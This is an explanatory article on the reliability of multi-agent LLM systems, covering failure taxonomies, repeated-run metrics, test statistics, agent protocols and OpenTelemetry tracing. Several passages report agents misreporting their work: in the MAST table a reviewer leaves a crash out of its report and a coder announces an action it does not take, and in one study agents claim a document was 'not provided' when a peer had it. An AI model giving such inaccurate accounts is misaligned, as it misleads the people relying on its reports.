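# How to build and test reliable multi-agent AI systems: tracing, reproducibility, interoperability and fault tolerance

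## What reliability means when several AI agents work together

A multi-agent AI system is a set of programs, called agents, that pass messages or work products to one another to complete a task. Each agent has a large language model at its core. The model chooses actions step by step, usually by calling tools such as a web browser, a database or a test runner, and receives the result of each action before choosing the next. Developers divide work among agents because different jobs need different tools and permissions, and because a second agent may catch errors the first one missed. However, information can be lost as it passes between agents, and a system can fail even when every agent does its own job correctly.

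In a small team of agents that writes software, a planner turns a user's request into a list of requirements, a coder writes the program, and a reviewer tests it and either approves it or sends it back. A user asks for a script that adds up a month's invoices in euros, and some of the invoices are in dollars. The planner leaves the currency conversion off the list. The coder writes a program that meets every listed requirement, the reviewer checks it against the same list and approves it, and the user receives a wrong total. Engineers call this a silent failure because it raises no exception or alarm, so the run looks successful.

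### Who sends messages to whom

A system's topology is the pattern of who sends messages to whom. In a chain, the planner hands its list to the coder, and the coder hands the program to the reviewer. In a hierarchy, an orchestrator, which can be an agent or an ordinary program, assigns work to the other agents and collects the results. In a flat group, every agent reads what the others write, and the group settles on an answer by discussion or vote. Many systems mix these patterns.

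How likely the agents are to discover the planner's omission depends on whether they work in a chain, a hierarchy or a flat group. In a chain, the coder sees only the planner's list, so nobody downstream can notice the gap unless the reviewer also receives the user's original request. In a hierarchy, the coder can send a question back up, but a wrong instruction from the orchestrator reaches everyone below it. In a flat group, all three agents have read the request and any of them can object, but the objection then has to prevail against the majority.

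Changing a team's structure or size may affect its reliability less than one would expect. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) recorded group discussions among language models and used the same questions to compare set-ups that differed in a single factor. Adding a hierarchy made the groups switch back and forth less between answers but did not lower their overall failure rate. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce it either. The models were open-weight, several of them small, and the groups debated answers to set questions, so the result may not apply to a team with a real division of labour.

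### Capability and reliability

A system is capable if it can do a task at all, and reliable if it does the task every time, despite ordinary disturbances such as a reworded request, a slow tool or a renamed table column. A team of agents that produces the correct invoice script in seven runs out of ten is capable. That may be enough for a programmer who reads each script before using it, but a company that runs the team unattended every night will get a wrong total about three nights in ten.

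AI agents have improved more in capability than in reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running every task five times. They used 165 general assistant problems from GAIA and the 26 tasks with verified answers from τ-bench, a customer service simulation. The overall reliability score, which combines measures of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly across 24 months of releases. The gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again.

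Rabanser and colleagues tested agents working alone. The agents coped well when the experimenters made tools time out or return errors, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. In a team, another model writes many of the instructions, and its wording varies from run to run, so sensitivity to phrasing is probably a bigger problem for a team than for a single agent.

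### From fault to failure

Dependability engineering, the discipline behind aircraft computers and telephone exchanges, distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

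Suppose the planner's standing instructions limit its list to five items. That limit is the fault. It stays dormant as long as requests have five requirements or fewer, and the invoice request, which has six, activates it. The list without the currency conversion is the error, and the wrong total the user receives is the failure. In a month when all the invoices are in euros, the same error does no harm. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the outside of a system, because some redundancy stops them or the service never needs the incorrect part of the state.

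The chain repeats at every boundary between agents. Considered alone, the planner has already failed when it hands over an incomplete list. The coder receives that failure as an external fault, builds on it and passes a new failure to the reviewer. The word "adjudged" matters because naming the cause of a failed run takes some judgement, even when the record is complete. One engineer may blame the five-item limit and another the decision to withhold the original request from the reviewer, and changing either could have prevented the failure.

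Four properties of a system bear on this chain, and each answers a practical question.

- Observability is the degree to which the records of a run show what each agent received, did and sent. Where did the conversion disappear?
- Reproducibility is the degree to which repeating a run under the same conditions gives the same steps or the same result. Will the planner drop the same item tomorrow, so that an engineer can test a repair?
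- Interoperability is the ability of independently built agents to exchange messages and act on them correctly. If another company supplies the reviewer, will it read the coder's output as the coder meant it?
- Fault tolerance is the ability to avoid failures in the presence of faults. Does the user get the right total even though the planner slipped?

Two open protocols standardise the connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. A server publishes a description of each tool it offers, and the agent discovers and calls the tools at run time. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the software kits for MCP had passed 400 million downloads a month when the current specification appeared in July 2026. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to one another, including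 agents from different vendors that keep their inner workings private. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the four objects that A2A defines. An Agent Card identifies an agent and lists the work it accepts. A Task is a unit of work with a status that both sides can follow, a Message carries content between them, and an Artifact is the finished output. Version 1.0 of A2A dates from March 2026, and in August the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation. The coder in the example would use MCP to reach its test runner and A2A to send its program to another company's reviewer.

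### What happens when steps multiply

A short calculation shows why long tasks are hard. Suppose that a task takes five steps and that each step comes out right 95% of the time. If errors at different steps are independent, and if nobody catches any of them, the run succeeds only when all five steps do:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

If each step succeeds 95% of the time and steps fail independently, almost one in four five-step runs will fail. The success rate drops to about 60% with ten steps and about 36% with twenty. For a team of agents to finish five steps correctly 95% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99% of the time.

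Neither assumption holds in real systems. The assumption that nobody catches errors is the easier one to correct. Let *p* be the chance that a step comes out right and *c* the chance that a later check finds and fixes an error. The effective success rate of a step is *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*. If the reviewer catches half of all errors, the success rate per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, and the five-step run succeeds about 88% of the time. If it catches nine in ten, the run succeeds about 97.5% of the time. Under these assumptions, adding a good check improves the result as much as using a much better coder.

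Agents' errors are not always independent, because a hard request can cause several agents to fail in the same run. The errors are then concentrated in fewer runs, so a chain without checks succeeds more than 77% of the time. In the extreme case, where all five steps fail on exactly the same runs, it succeeds 95% of the time. Shared errors become a problem when the system depends on checking. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the coder may misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way, so that *c* is lowest for the errors the coder tends to make.

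Pitre and colleagues examined 7,300 attempts at a task, of which 3,543 ended in a wrong answer. They compared the 3,211 failures that involved more than one round of discussion with 500 successful discussions, and found at least one error in 91.2% of the successes. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both the failures and the successes. A wrong framing of the problem persisted through the discussion in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes. Part of this gap is true by definition, since a group that ends on a wrong answer has not corrected it. The equal rates of reasoning errors are harder to explain this way, and they suggest that success depended heavily on how the agents handled their mistakes.

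The same study offers weaker evidence on shared blind spots. Groups whose members all ran on one model had fewer communication failures than mixed groups but failed to recover more often, as one would expect if agents running on the same model understand one another easily and miss the same things. But the rates of premature agreement and ignored corrections did not change significantly with the choice of model.

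### The MAST taxonomy

Developers need a specific diagnosis of a multi-agent system's failure before they can act on it. The most widely used catalogue of such failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). They collected 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent frameworks, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, which imitate a software company with agents in roles such as programmer and tester. Human experts read about 150 of the runs, derived the failure categories from them, and revised the definitions until they agreed closely on how to apply them. A language model then applied the definitions to the larger collection. Its labels matched the experts' 94% of the time, according to a summary by Meiklejohn (2026), *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*.

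The result is 14 failure modes in three groups. The percentages add up to 100, so each is a share of the failures found, not of the runs. The last column shows what each mode would look like in the invoice team.

| Group | Failure mode | Share | What it could look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | The coder uses a different programming language from the one requested |
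| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% | The reviewer rewrites the program instead of testing it |
| | Step repetition | 15.7% | The coder makes the same repair again and again |
| | Loss of conversation history | 2.8% | The coder drops a requirement from earlier in the exchange |
| | Unawareness of when to stop | 12.4% | The team keeps revising a finished script |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32%) | Conversation reset | 2.2% | The discussion starts again from the original request |
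| | Failure to ask for clarification | 6.8% | The coder guesses which exchange rate to use |
| | Task derailment | 7.4% | The team drifts into designing a website |
| | Information withholding | 0.85% | The reviewer sees a crash and leaves it out of its report |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | The coder receives the report and changes nothing |
| | Mismatch of reasoning and action | 13.2% | The coder announces a currency conversion and writes code without one |
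| Task verification (24%) | Premature termination | 6.2% | The team delivers before the reviewer has finished |
| | Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% | The reviewer confirms that the script runs and never checks the total |
| | Incorrect verification | 9.1% | The reviewer compares the total with a wrong figure and approves it |

The frameworks failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. These figures are out of date because they come from models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, which several later generations have replaced. They also cannot be used to rank one design above another, because the frameworks were tested on different benchmarks.

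The failure categories also need careful interpretation, because they include failures that a single agent can have, such as repeating a step or announcing one action and taking another. Excluding mismatches between reasoning and action lowers the share of inter-agent misalignment from 32% to 19%. Much of what went wrong in these teams could therefore have happened to an agent working alone. Better messaging would not fix all of the remaining failures. Meiklejohn also describes Silo-Bench, a set of 1,620 experiments in which agents exchanged the right information but failed to combine it into the right answer.

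The mix of failure modes also changes with the system. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that can consult a stronger model, applied MAST to its own failed runs and found mostly ignored input and incorrect verification. Ignored input had been among the rarest modes in the original collection. In the new study, ignored input was prominent on SWE-bench, where agents repair real software, and much less so on a customer-service benchmark. Builders can safely use MAST's categories, but they have to measure how often each failure occurs in their own system.

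MAST also assumes that all the agents work for the same user. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* and used recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They gave each agent its own documents, tools and employer, recorded more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, and derived 20 failure modes. Lead agents tended to contact their peers only when the task's wording pointed to them, and some reported a document as "not provided" when a peer they had never asked had it. The researchers chose the scenarios to expose failures, so the runs are weak evidence of how often these failures happen in ordinary use. Agents sometimes re-ran a peer's calculation, but no agent in any run went back to a source to check a peer's factual claim. The value of *c* was therefore zero for errors in those claims, and a system that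 needs this check must have it built into the protocol or the orchestrator.

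## Setting a reliability target and measuring it

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure, for a stated period and under stated conditions. To set a target, a builder has to decide what counts as a failure, what mix of work the system will handle and under what conditions the target must hold. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet settle these points for AI agents in general, because an agent may encounter any web page, tool or instruction. They are easier to settle for a particular system. The invoice team does one job for one company, so its owner can write down all three before the first test.

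### Demands and failures

A demand is one request for the system's service, such as one set of invoices to add up. The definition of failure should be precise enough that two people judging the same result would agree. The invoice team might fail a demand if its total differs from the accountant's by more than a cent, no total arrives by six in the morning, or the agents alter any invoice file. Without the rule about files, a run that produced the right total but damaged the records would count as a success.

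The customer-service benchmark *τ-bench* applies such a rule automatically. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) wrote each task so that company policy allows only one correct final state of the database. A program compares the actual state with the correct one and checks that the agent's replies contain the required information. The researchers acknowledge that an agent can pass both checks and still break the policy, for instance by processing a return that the customer never confirmed.

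The rule or the answer key can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues report that 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench contained errors, such as false answers or ambiguous instructions, and that every agent's accuracy improved when those tasks were excluded. Flaws in a test can also raise scores. In GAIA, a set of general assistant problems, agents could find the answers in a file stored beside the task and in copies of the benchmark online. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the researchers blocked both routes before their final runs. It is worth reading a sample of passed and failed runs by hand before relying on any success rate.

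### The operational profile

A system's operational profile is the set of task types it receives in use and how often each occurs. Suppose the company's records show three types of invoice request, and the team has tested each type separately.

| Type of request | Share of requests | Success rate in tests |
|---|---|---|
| One currency | 70% | 98% |
| Several currencies | 25% | 80% |
| Credit notes or corrections | 5% | 50% |

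The expected success rate in use is the weighted average, 0.70 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.50 ≈ 91%. A test suite with equal numbers of each type would give 76%. If the company opened a foreign office and the shares moved to 30%, 60% and 10%, the expected rate would fall to 82% without any change to the agents.

The profile also shows that requests with credit notes make up 5% of the work but about 28% of the failures, so the owner may want to set a separate target for them or send them to a person. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that running the same tests more often does not help if the mix of requests is wrong. For a new system, the first profile is a guess, and the owner should replace it with figures from real requests as soon as they are available.

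### Succeeding once, at least once and every time

Agents can succeed and fail at the same task on different attempts, so testers repeat each task and report more than one measure.

- pass@1 is the average chance that a single attempt succeeds.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at the same task succeeds.
- pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all *k* attempts at the same task succeed.

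Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where every customer needs a correct result. The best model they tested in 2024, GPT-4o, solved about 61% of retail tasks in one attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Recent models still score lower when they must succeed repeatedly. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on 507 business workflows. Claude Opus 5 fell from a pass@1 of 66.5% to a pass^20 of 47.5%. The open-weight model Kimi-K3 fell from 57.4% to 17.6%, so the difference between the two models grew from about 9 points to about 30.

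If a task succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate of pass^k is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). A task that succeeds in eight of ten runs has an estimated pass^5 of 56/252, or about 0.22. Raising the observed 0.8 to the fifth power gives 0.33, but Milletarì and Kundu show that this method overestimates pass^k on average. The tester computes the estimate for each task and then averages over tasks.

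Rabanser and colleagues use a further measure, outcome consistency. They compute (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and average the results across tasks. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed.

A steady system and an erratic one can both succeed in 80% of runs. The steady system always solves the same eight of ten tasks and never solves the other two. The erratic system has an 80% chance of solving each task.

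| Measure | Steady system | Erratic system |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

These systems need different fixes. The owner of the steady system can identify the two kinds of task it never solves and stop assigning them to it. The erratic system has no such tasks to exclude, but it would benefit greatly from a reviewer that detects wrong results and triggers another attempt. Its pass@5 of almost 1 helps a customer only if something identifies the successful attempt.

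Outcome consistency should never appear without a success rate, because a system that fails every task every time also scores 1. On Princeton University's tracker, the least accurate of 15 agents succeeds 16.7% of the time and has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80. The measure also overstates consistency when there are few runs, since they can easily agree by luck. With *K* runs per task, its expected value is (2*p* − 1)² + 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*. With five runs, the erratic system would score 0.49 on average instead of 0.36.

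pass^k describes repetitions of one task, so it suits a company that sends the same request every night. For five different requests drawn at random from the profile, both systems have a 0.8⁵, or 0.33, chance of succeeding on all five. A company with varied work should therefore use pass@1 weighted by the profile, and use pass^k to check whether its failures are predictable.

Testers can also sort the tasks by whether they always, sometimes or never succeed, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, does this for five runs of one mid-range model. Of 32 test cases, 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 gave mixed results. A developer would start with those 16 when looking for the cause of the variation.

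### How many tasks and how many runs

A tester with a budget of 400 runs can try 400 tasks once, or 20 tasks 20 times. The choice affects how precise the result is. If *M* is the number of tasks and *N* the number of runs per task, Milletarì and Kundu show that the variance of the measured success rate is

*τ*²/*M* + *w*/(*MN*)

Here *τ*² is the variance in true success rates between tasks, and *w* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), the random variation within a task. Extra runs reduce only the second term, while extra tasks reduce both.

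Suppose a tester draws ten tasks at random from the profile and runs each five times. For the steady system, *τ*² is 0.16 and *w* is zero, so repeating a task adds no information and the standard error is 13 percentage points. For the erratic system, *τ*² is zero and *w* is 0.16, so every run adds information and the standard error is 6 points.

A common mistake is to treat all the runs as independent. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and measured a success rate of 48%. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but counting the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5, which would wrongly shrink the 95% margin of error from about 14 points to about 5. To estimate performance in use, it is better to devote most of the budget to new tasks, with enough repetitions to tell a steady system from an erratic one.

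A tester comparing two versions of a system should run both on the same tasks, so that differences in task difficulty largely cancel out. Random variation remains and is larger than many published improvements. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 coding-agent set-ups ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each set-up's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The variation persisted at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable next word.

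The standard deviation between repeated scores was typically 1.5 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with this much variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 full runs of the benchmark for each version, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures assume a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. They follow the rule *n* ≈ 16(*σ*/*δ*)², where *n* is the number of runs per version, *σ* is the standard deviation and *δ* is the improvement. With only 50 similar tasks, *σ* would be about 4.7 points, and detecting a 2-point improvement would take about 90 runs per version.

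Average scores can also hide regressions. Milletarì and Kundu tested a model on 104 banking-support tasks before and after extra training, and its mean success rate rose from 48% to 62%. The observed rate rose on 69 tasks, fell on 28 and stayed the same on seven. Some of these changes were due to chance, since only 46 were statistically significant on their own.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* uses McNemar's test to judge such changes. The test compares the number of tasks that only the new version solves every time with the number that only the old version solves every time, and ignores the rest. If the versions were equally good, a task would be as likely to fall into one group as the other. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 3, in either direction, would then occur only about 3.5% of the time, so a 12 to 3 split in favor of the new version would be fairly good evidence of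 an improvement.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a system completes *n* independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean test is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that the test leaves plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Ten clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. A tester needs 300 clean runs to claim a failure rate below 1%, and 3,000 to claim one below 0.1%. If one run fails, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of runs, so a tester who sees one failure in 300 runs can claim only that the failure rate is below 1.6%.

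The runs must be independent draws from the operational profile. A team that runs ten tasks 30 times each has 300 runs but only ten independent draws. If each kind of task either always succeeds or always fails, the repetitions add no information, and the bound for the whole profile is 26%. The runs must also use the version that will go into service. A new model or a rewritten planner instruction makes the old result doubtful, so a careful owner would repeat the test.

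The calculation also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the checking program catches only half of them, 300 apparently clean runs support an upper bound of 2% on the failure rate rather than 1%. Silent failures therefore affect testing as well as use, and improving the check may strengthen the claim more than extra runs would.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a commentary on their own study, estimate that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting would need to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before it no longer mattered how it failed. Showing this by testing would take between 3,000 and 300,000 runs without a failure. Few organisations could run enough tests of the whole system to reach the upper end of that range, so most would need other evidence, such as separate tests of each safeguard.

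### Twelve measures for 15 models

The study by Rabanser and colleagues is the broadest attempt so far to measure agent behavior beyond average success. It uses four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, and splits them into twelve metrics. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents on Princeton University's tracker, where 1 is the best score.

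| Dimension | Metric | What a high score means | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeated runs all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Mix of actions | Runs use the same kinds of action | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Order of actions | Runs take actions in a similar order | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Cost and time vary little | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
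| | Environment | Accuracy holds when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompts | Accuracy holds when instructions are reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Confidence is higher for successes than for failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | Confidence is close to the actual result on each task | 0.43–0.84 |
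| Safety | Compliance | Few runs break a rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | Violations are minor when they occur | 0.39–0.88 |

The researchers set the temperature to 0 where the model allowed it. The most consistent agent, with an outcome score of 0.87, still gave mixed results over its five runs on roughly one task in six, and the least consistent, at 0.55, did so on at least 47% of tasks. A formula error in the researchers' first draft gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, so outcome scores quoted from early 2026 are not comparable with these.

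To test rewording, another model wrote five versions of each instruction, with the typos, abbreviations and fragments that real users produce. The most sensitive agent lost about a quarter of its accuracy. Eight of the 15 agents lost none when tools failed. However, the faults were milder than the injection rate of 0.2 per tool call suggests. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the test program retries a faulty call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. At those rates, only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would end in an error that the agent sees.

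Calibration, or how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, has improved noticeably in recent models. To measure it, each agent was asked after a task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. An agent that reports 80% confidence every time and succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its owner cannot tell which results to check. That requires discrimination, the ability to report higher confidence on successes than on failures, for which a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The most accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 80% of the time but scores 0.54 on discrimination, so a system that sends low-confidence results to a person would catch few of its failures.

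Larger models tended to be better calibrated, more robust and safer than smaller ones, but smaller models were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways, so their behavior varies more between runs. Another reason may be that small models fail hard tasks every time, which counts as consistent.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using only the Brier score for predictability. It excludes safety because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Outcome consistency makes up only one ninth of the score, and a builder might reasonably want to give it more weight. The agent with the highest overall score, 0.87, ranks third on outcome consistency. The overall score is also not a probability of success, since an agent that succeeds 28% of the time and one that succeeds 47% of the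 time both score 0.76.

The evidence has other limits. The researchers left teams of agents for future work. They ran each of the two benchmarks with only one agent program, and the same models might behave differently in other programs. The 26 τ-bench tasks are too few for fine comparisons. If an agent either always or never solves a given task, a success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. In late November 2026, the newest models on Princeton University's tracker were still GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all from April and May.

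Rabanser and colleagues also discuss whether separate measures of reliability will remain necessary, since an agent that always succeeds is automatically consistent. A linear extrapolation of their results reaches perfect reliability in about three years, but they doubt it because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%. That expectation is a forecast, and the slow progress they measured depends partly on how they defined the metrics.

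### Putting the conditions into the target

A target should also specify how much rewording and how many tool faults the system must withstand. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combines both factors with repeated runs in one measure, *R*(*k*, *ε*, *λ*). It is the average pass^k over a set of tasks when testers alter the instructions to degree *ε* and inject tool faults at intensity *λ*. At *ε* = 0.1, they substitute synonyms and reorder the details of a request. At *ε* = 0.2, they also add irrelevant information and corrections partway through. At *λ* = 0.1, between 5% and 10% of tool calls fail.

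Gupta tried this on 20 tasks with two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, with only two runs per task. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% at *ε* = 0.2, or 14 more failures in 160 runs. With faults added as well, *R* fell to 84.0%. The experiment is too small to predict how far another system's success rate would fall, but the measure is a convenient way to state a target.

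For the invoice team, a target of *R*(20, 0.1, 0.1) ≥ 0.90 would mean at least a 90% chance of getting the same request right on 20 nights in a row, despite small changes in wording and occasional tool failures. If the nights are independent, the team has to succeed about 99.5% of the time on that request, because 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90. Demonstrating this would take about 570 runs under those conditions with no failures, by the rule for clean tests.

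## Recording what the agents do

When a test run fails, the owner of the invoice team has to find out where the currency conversion disappeared. Conventional monitoring shows whether a service is running, how fast it responds and whether it returns errors, so it would miss a silent failure like this one. *You can't debug what you can't see* (2026), published by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source infrastructure projects, lists questions that engineers ask about agents: why one task cost far more than usual, why an agent kept calling the same tool, and whether it did what it said it did.

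Answering these questions requires a record of the whole run. *Agent observability*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), recommends treating the run, rather than any single call inside it, as the unit to observe.

### Spans, parents and trace identifiers

A trace is the structured record of one run, and it consists of spans. Each span describes one operation, such as a model call, a tool call or an agent's whole turn. It has a name, a start and end time, a status, and labelled values called attributes, such as the name of the model. It also has its own identifier, the identifier of its trace, and the identifier of its parent, the span that started it.

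In the invoice run, the first span covers the whole request and has no parent. The planner's turn is its child, and the planner's model call is a child of that turn. Software can rebuild the tree from the parent links even if the spans arrive out of order. Timestamps alone are less reliable, because clocks on different machines can differ by more than the time a message takes to arrive.

Inside one program, the tracing library records which span is open and makes it the parent of the next one. A coder agent running on another machine has no access to that record, so the message sent to it must include the identifiers. Engineers call this context propagation.

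1. The planner's tracing library opens a span for sending the message.
2. It writes the trace identifier and the identifier of the sending span into the message's metadata, apart from the text that the model reads.
3. The coder's library reads both identifiers when the message arrives.
4. It opens a span for receiving the message, with the same trace identifier and a reference to the sending span.
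5. Both agents export their spans to one store, which groups them by trace identifier.

Web requests usually carry these identifiers in a header called `traceparent`, which the World Wide Web Consortium has standardised. If a queue or gateway strips the identifiers, the coder's library starts a new trace, and an engineer sees two unconnected runs. Agents that wait for several messages need extra links, because a span has only one parent. For example, a reviewer that needs both the planner's list and the coder's program must record a link to the second message.

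### OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agents

Most new tracing tools build on OpenTelemetry, an open standard with free software kits for producing and collecting such records. It graduated from the CNCF's maturity process in May 2026, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026). Its semantic conventions standardize the names of spans and attributes, so one tool can read records from many frameworks.

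OpenTelemetry has a separate set of conventions for generative AI. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines an `invoke_agent` span for a call to an agent. The span can record the agent's name and version, the conversation it belongs to, the temperature, the number of input and output tokens (words or pieces of words), and the reason the model stopped writing. It has separate fields for the model that the program requested and the model that produced the response. Recording both matters when a provider silently points a general model name at a newer version. Tool calls have their own span, `execute_tool`.

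These fields expose crashes better than they expose silent failures. The conventions require an error type on a span only if its operation ended in an error, and the planner's call ended normally. The incomplete list would be visible only in the text of the planner's reply, which the conventions leave out unless a developer opts in. The version from before June 2026 lists eight kinds of operation, including model calls, retrieval and calls to agents, but none for a message between two agents that are already running.

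The conventions are still changing. In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository so that the working group could revise them without waiting for the core release cycle, according to Datadog. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that, as of 21 August, the new repository had no official release and was still marked "Development". Datadog's monthly summaries up to October mention no stable version.

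The main risk for a builder is that two agents in the same team use different names for the same thing. OpenTelemetry tells existing libraries to keep emitting their old version by default and to switch only when a developer sets an option. Other projects, such as OpenInference and OpenLLMetry, developed their own attribute names, which a talk at Open Source Summit Europe (2026) described as incompatible. Since May, OpenTelemetry's Collector, the program that receives and forwards spans, has included a component that translates between them. Checking the raw spans from each agent is still worthwhile before relying on a search across all of them, because a query for one attribute name skips agents that use another, without warning.

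### The trace model of llmmas-otel

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that adds the missing record of messages between agents. It wraps an existing team of agents and produces OpenTelemetry traces. A developer marks where a phase, an agent's turn or a message begins, usually with a short annotation in the code, and the tool creates and connects the spans.

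| Span | Main attributes | What they identify |
|---|---|---|
| Session | `session.id` | One complete run of a task |
| Segment | `segment.name`, `segment.order` | A phase of the work and its position in the run |
| Agent step | `agent.id`, `step.index` | The agent that acted and which of its turns this was |
| Message send and receive | `source_agent.id`, `target_agent.id`, `edge.id`, `message.id`, `channel`, `message.preview`, `message.sha256` | Who sent which message to whom, and a hint of its content |
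| Tool call | `tool.name`, `tool.call.id`, and optionally a preview and hash of the arguments | The tool and the particular call |
| Model call | `provider.name`, `request.model`, `request.id`, and optionally a preview and hash of the input | The model and the particular request |

A preview is a short extract of the text. The hash is a short code computed from the whole text with a standard method called SHA-256. Identical texts always give the same hash, and changing even one character gives a very different one.

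Seyedghorban and colleagues illustrate the model with two agents. A Planner calls a language model to write a short plan and sends it to a Coder, which calls a model to produce the answer. The trace has nine spans, shown here with invented values.

```
session             id: run-17
  segment           name: planning, order: 1
    agent_step      agent: Planner, step: 1
      llm_call      request: r1, input preview: "Write a script that..."
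      a2a_send      Planner to Coder, message: m1, hash: 9c4e...
  segment           name: coding, order: 2
    agent_step      agent: Coder, step: 1
      a2a_receive   Planner to Coder, message: m1, hash: 9c4e...
      llm_call      request: r2, input preview: "Follow this plan..."
```

An engineer looking for the lost currency conversion would start at the handoff. If `a2a_send` has no matching `a2a_receive`, the message never arrived. If the two hashes differ, something changed the text on the way. Here the hashes match, so the engineer can rule out the connection and compare the input and output of the Planner's model. A preview may be too short for this comparison. The main attributes cover a model's input and a tool's arguments, but not the model's output or the tool's result, so a team should store those as well.

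The researchers tried the tool on this small example and on ChatDev, the simulated software company in the MAST study. They also used the tool to inject faults, and found that the traces could capture how a delay spreads through a run. They did not test whether developers find the causes of failures any faster. Users still have to read the traces themselves, since llmmas-otel does not yet compare two runs or rank possible causes.

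### How much text to keep

Prompts and replies are the most useful part of a trace and the hardest to keep. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* excludes them by default because they are often large and sensitive. It suggests recording the full text on spans where volume and privacy rules allow, for example before a system goes into service. For production, it recommends storing the text separately and putting a reference on each span. Recording previews and hashes instead, as in llmmas-otel, is a compromise that takes less storage.

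| What the trace keeps | Storage | Privacy | Lost evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | Very small | Least exposure | Everything the agents read and wrote |
| Previews and hashes | Small | Previews can contain names or amounts | Any detail outside the preview |
| Full text on spans | Large, and sometimes above the trace store's size limits | Everyone with access to the traces can read it | None, unless the store cuts long texts |
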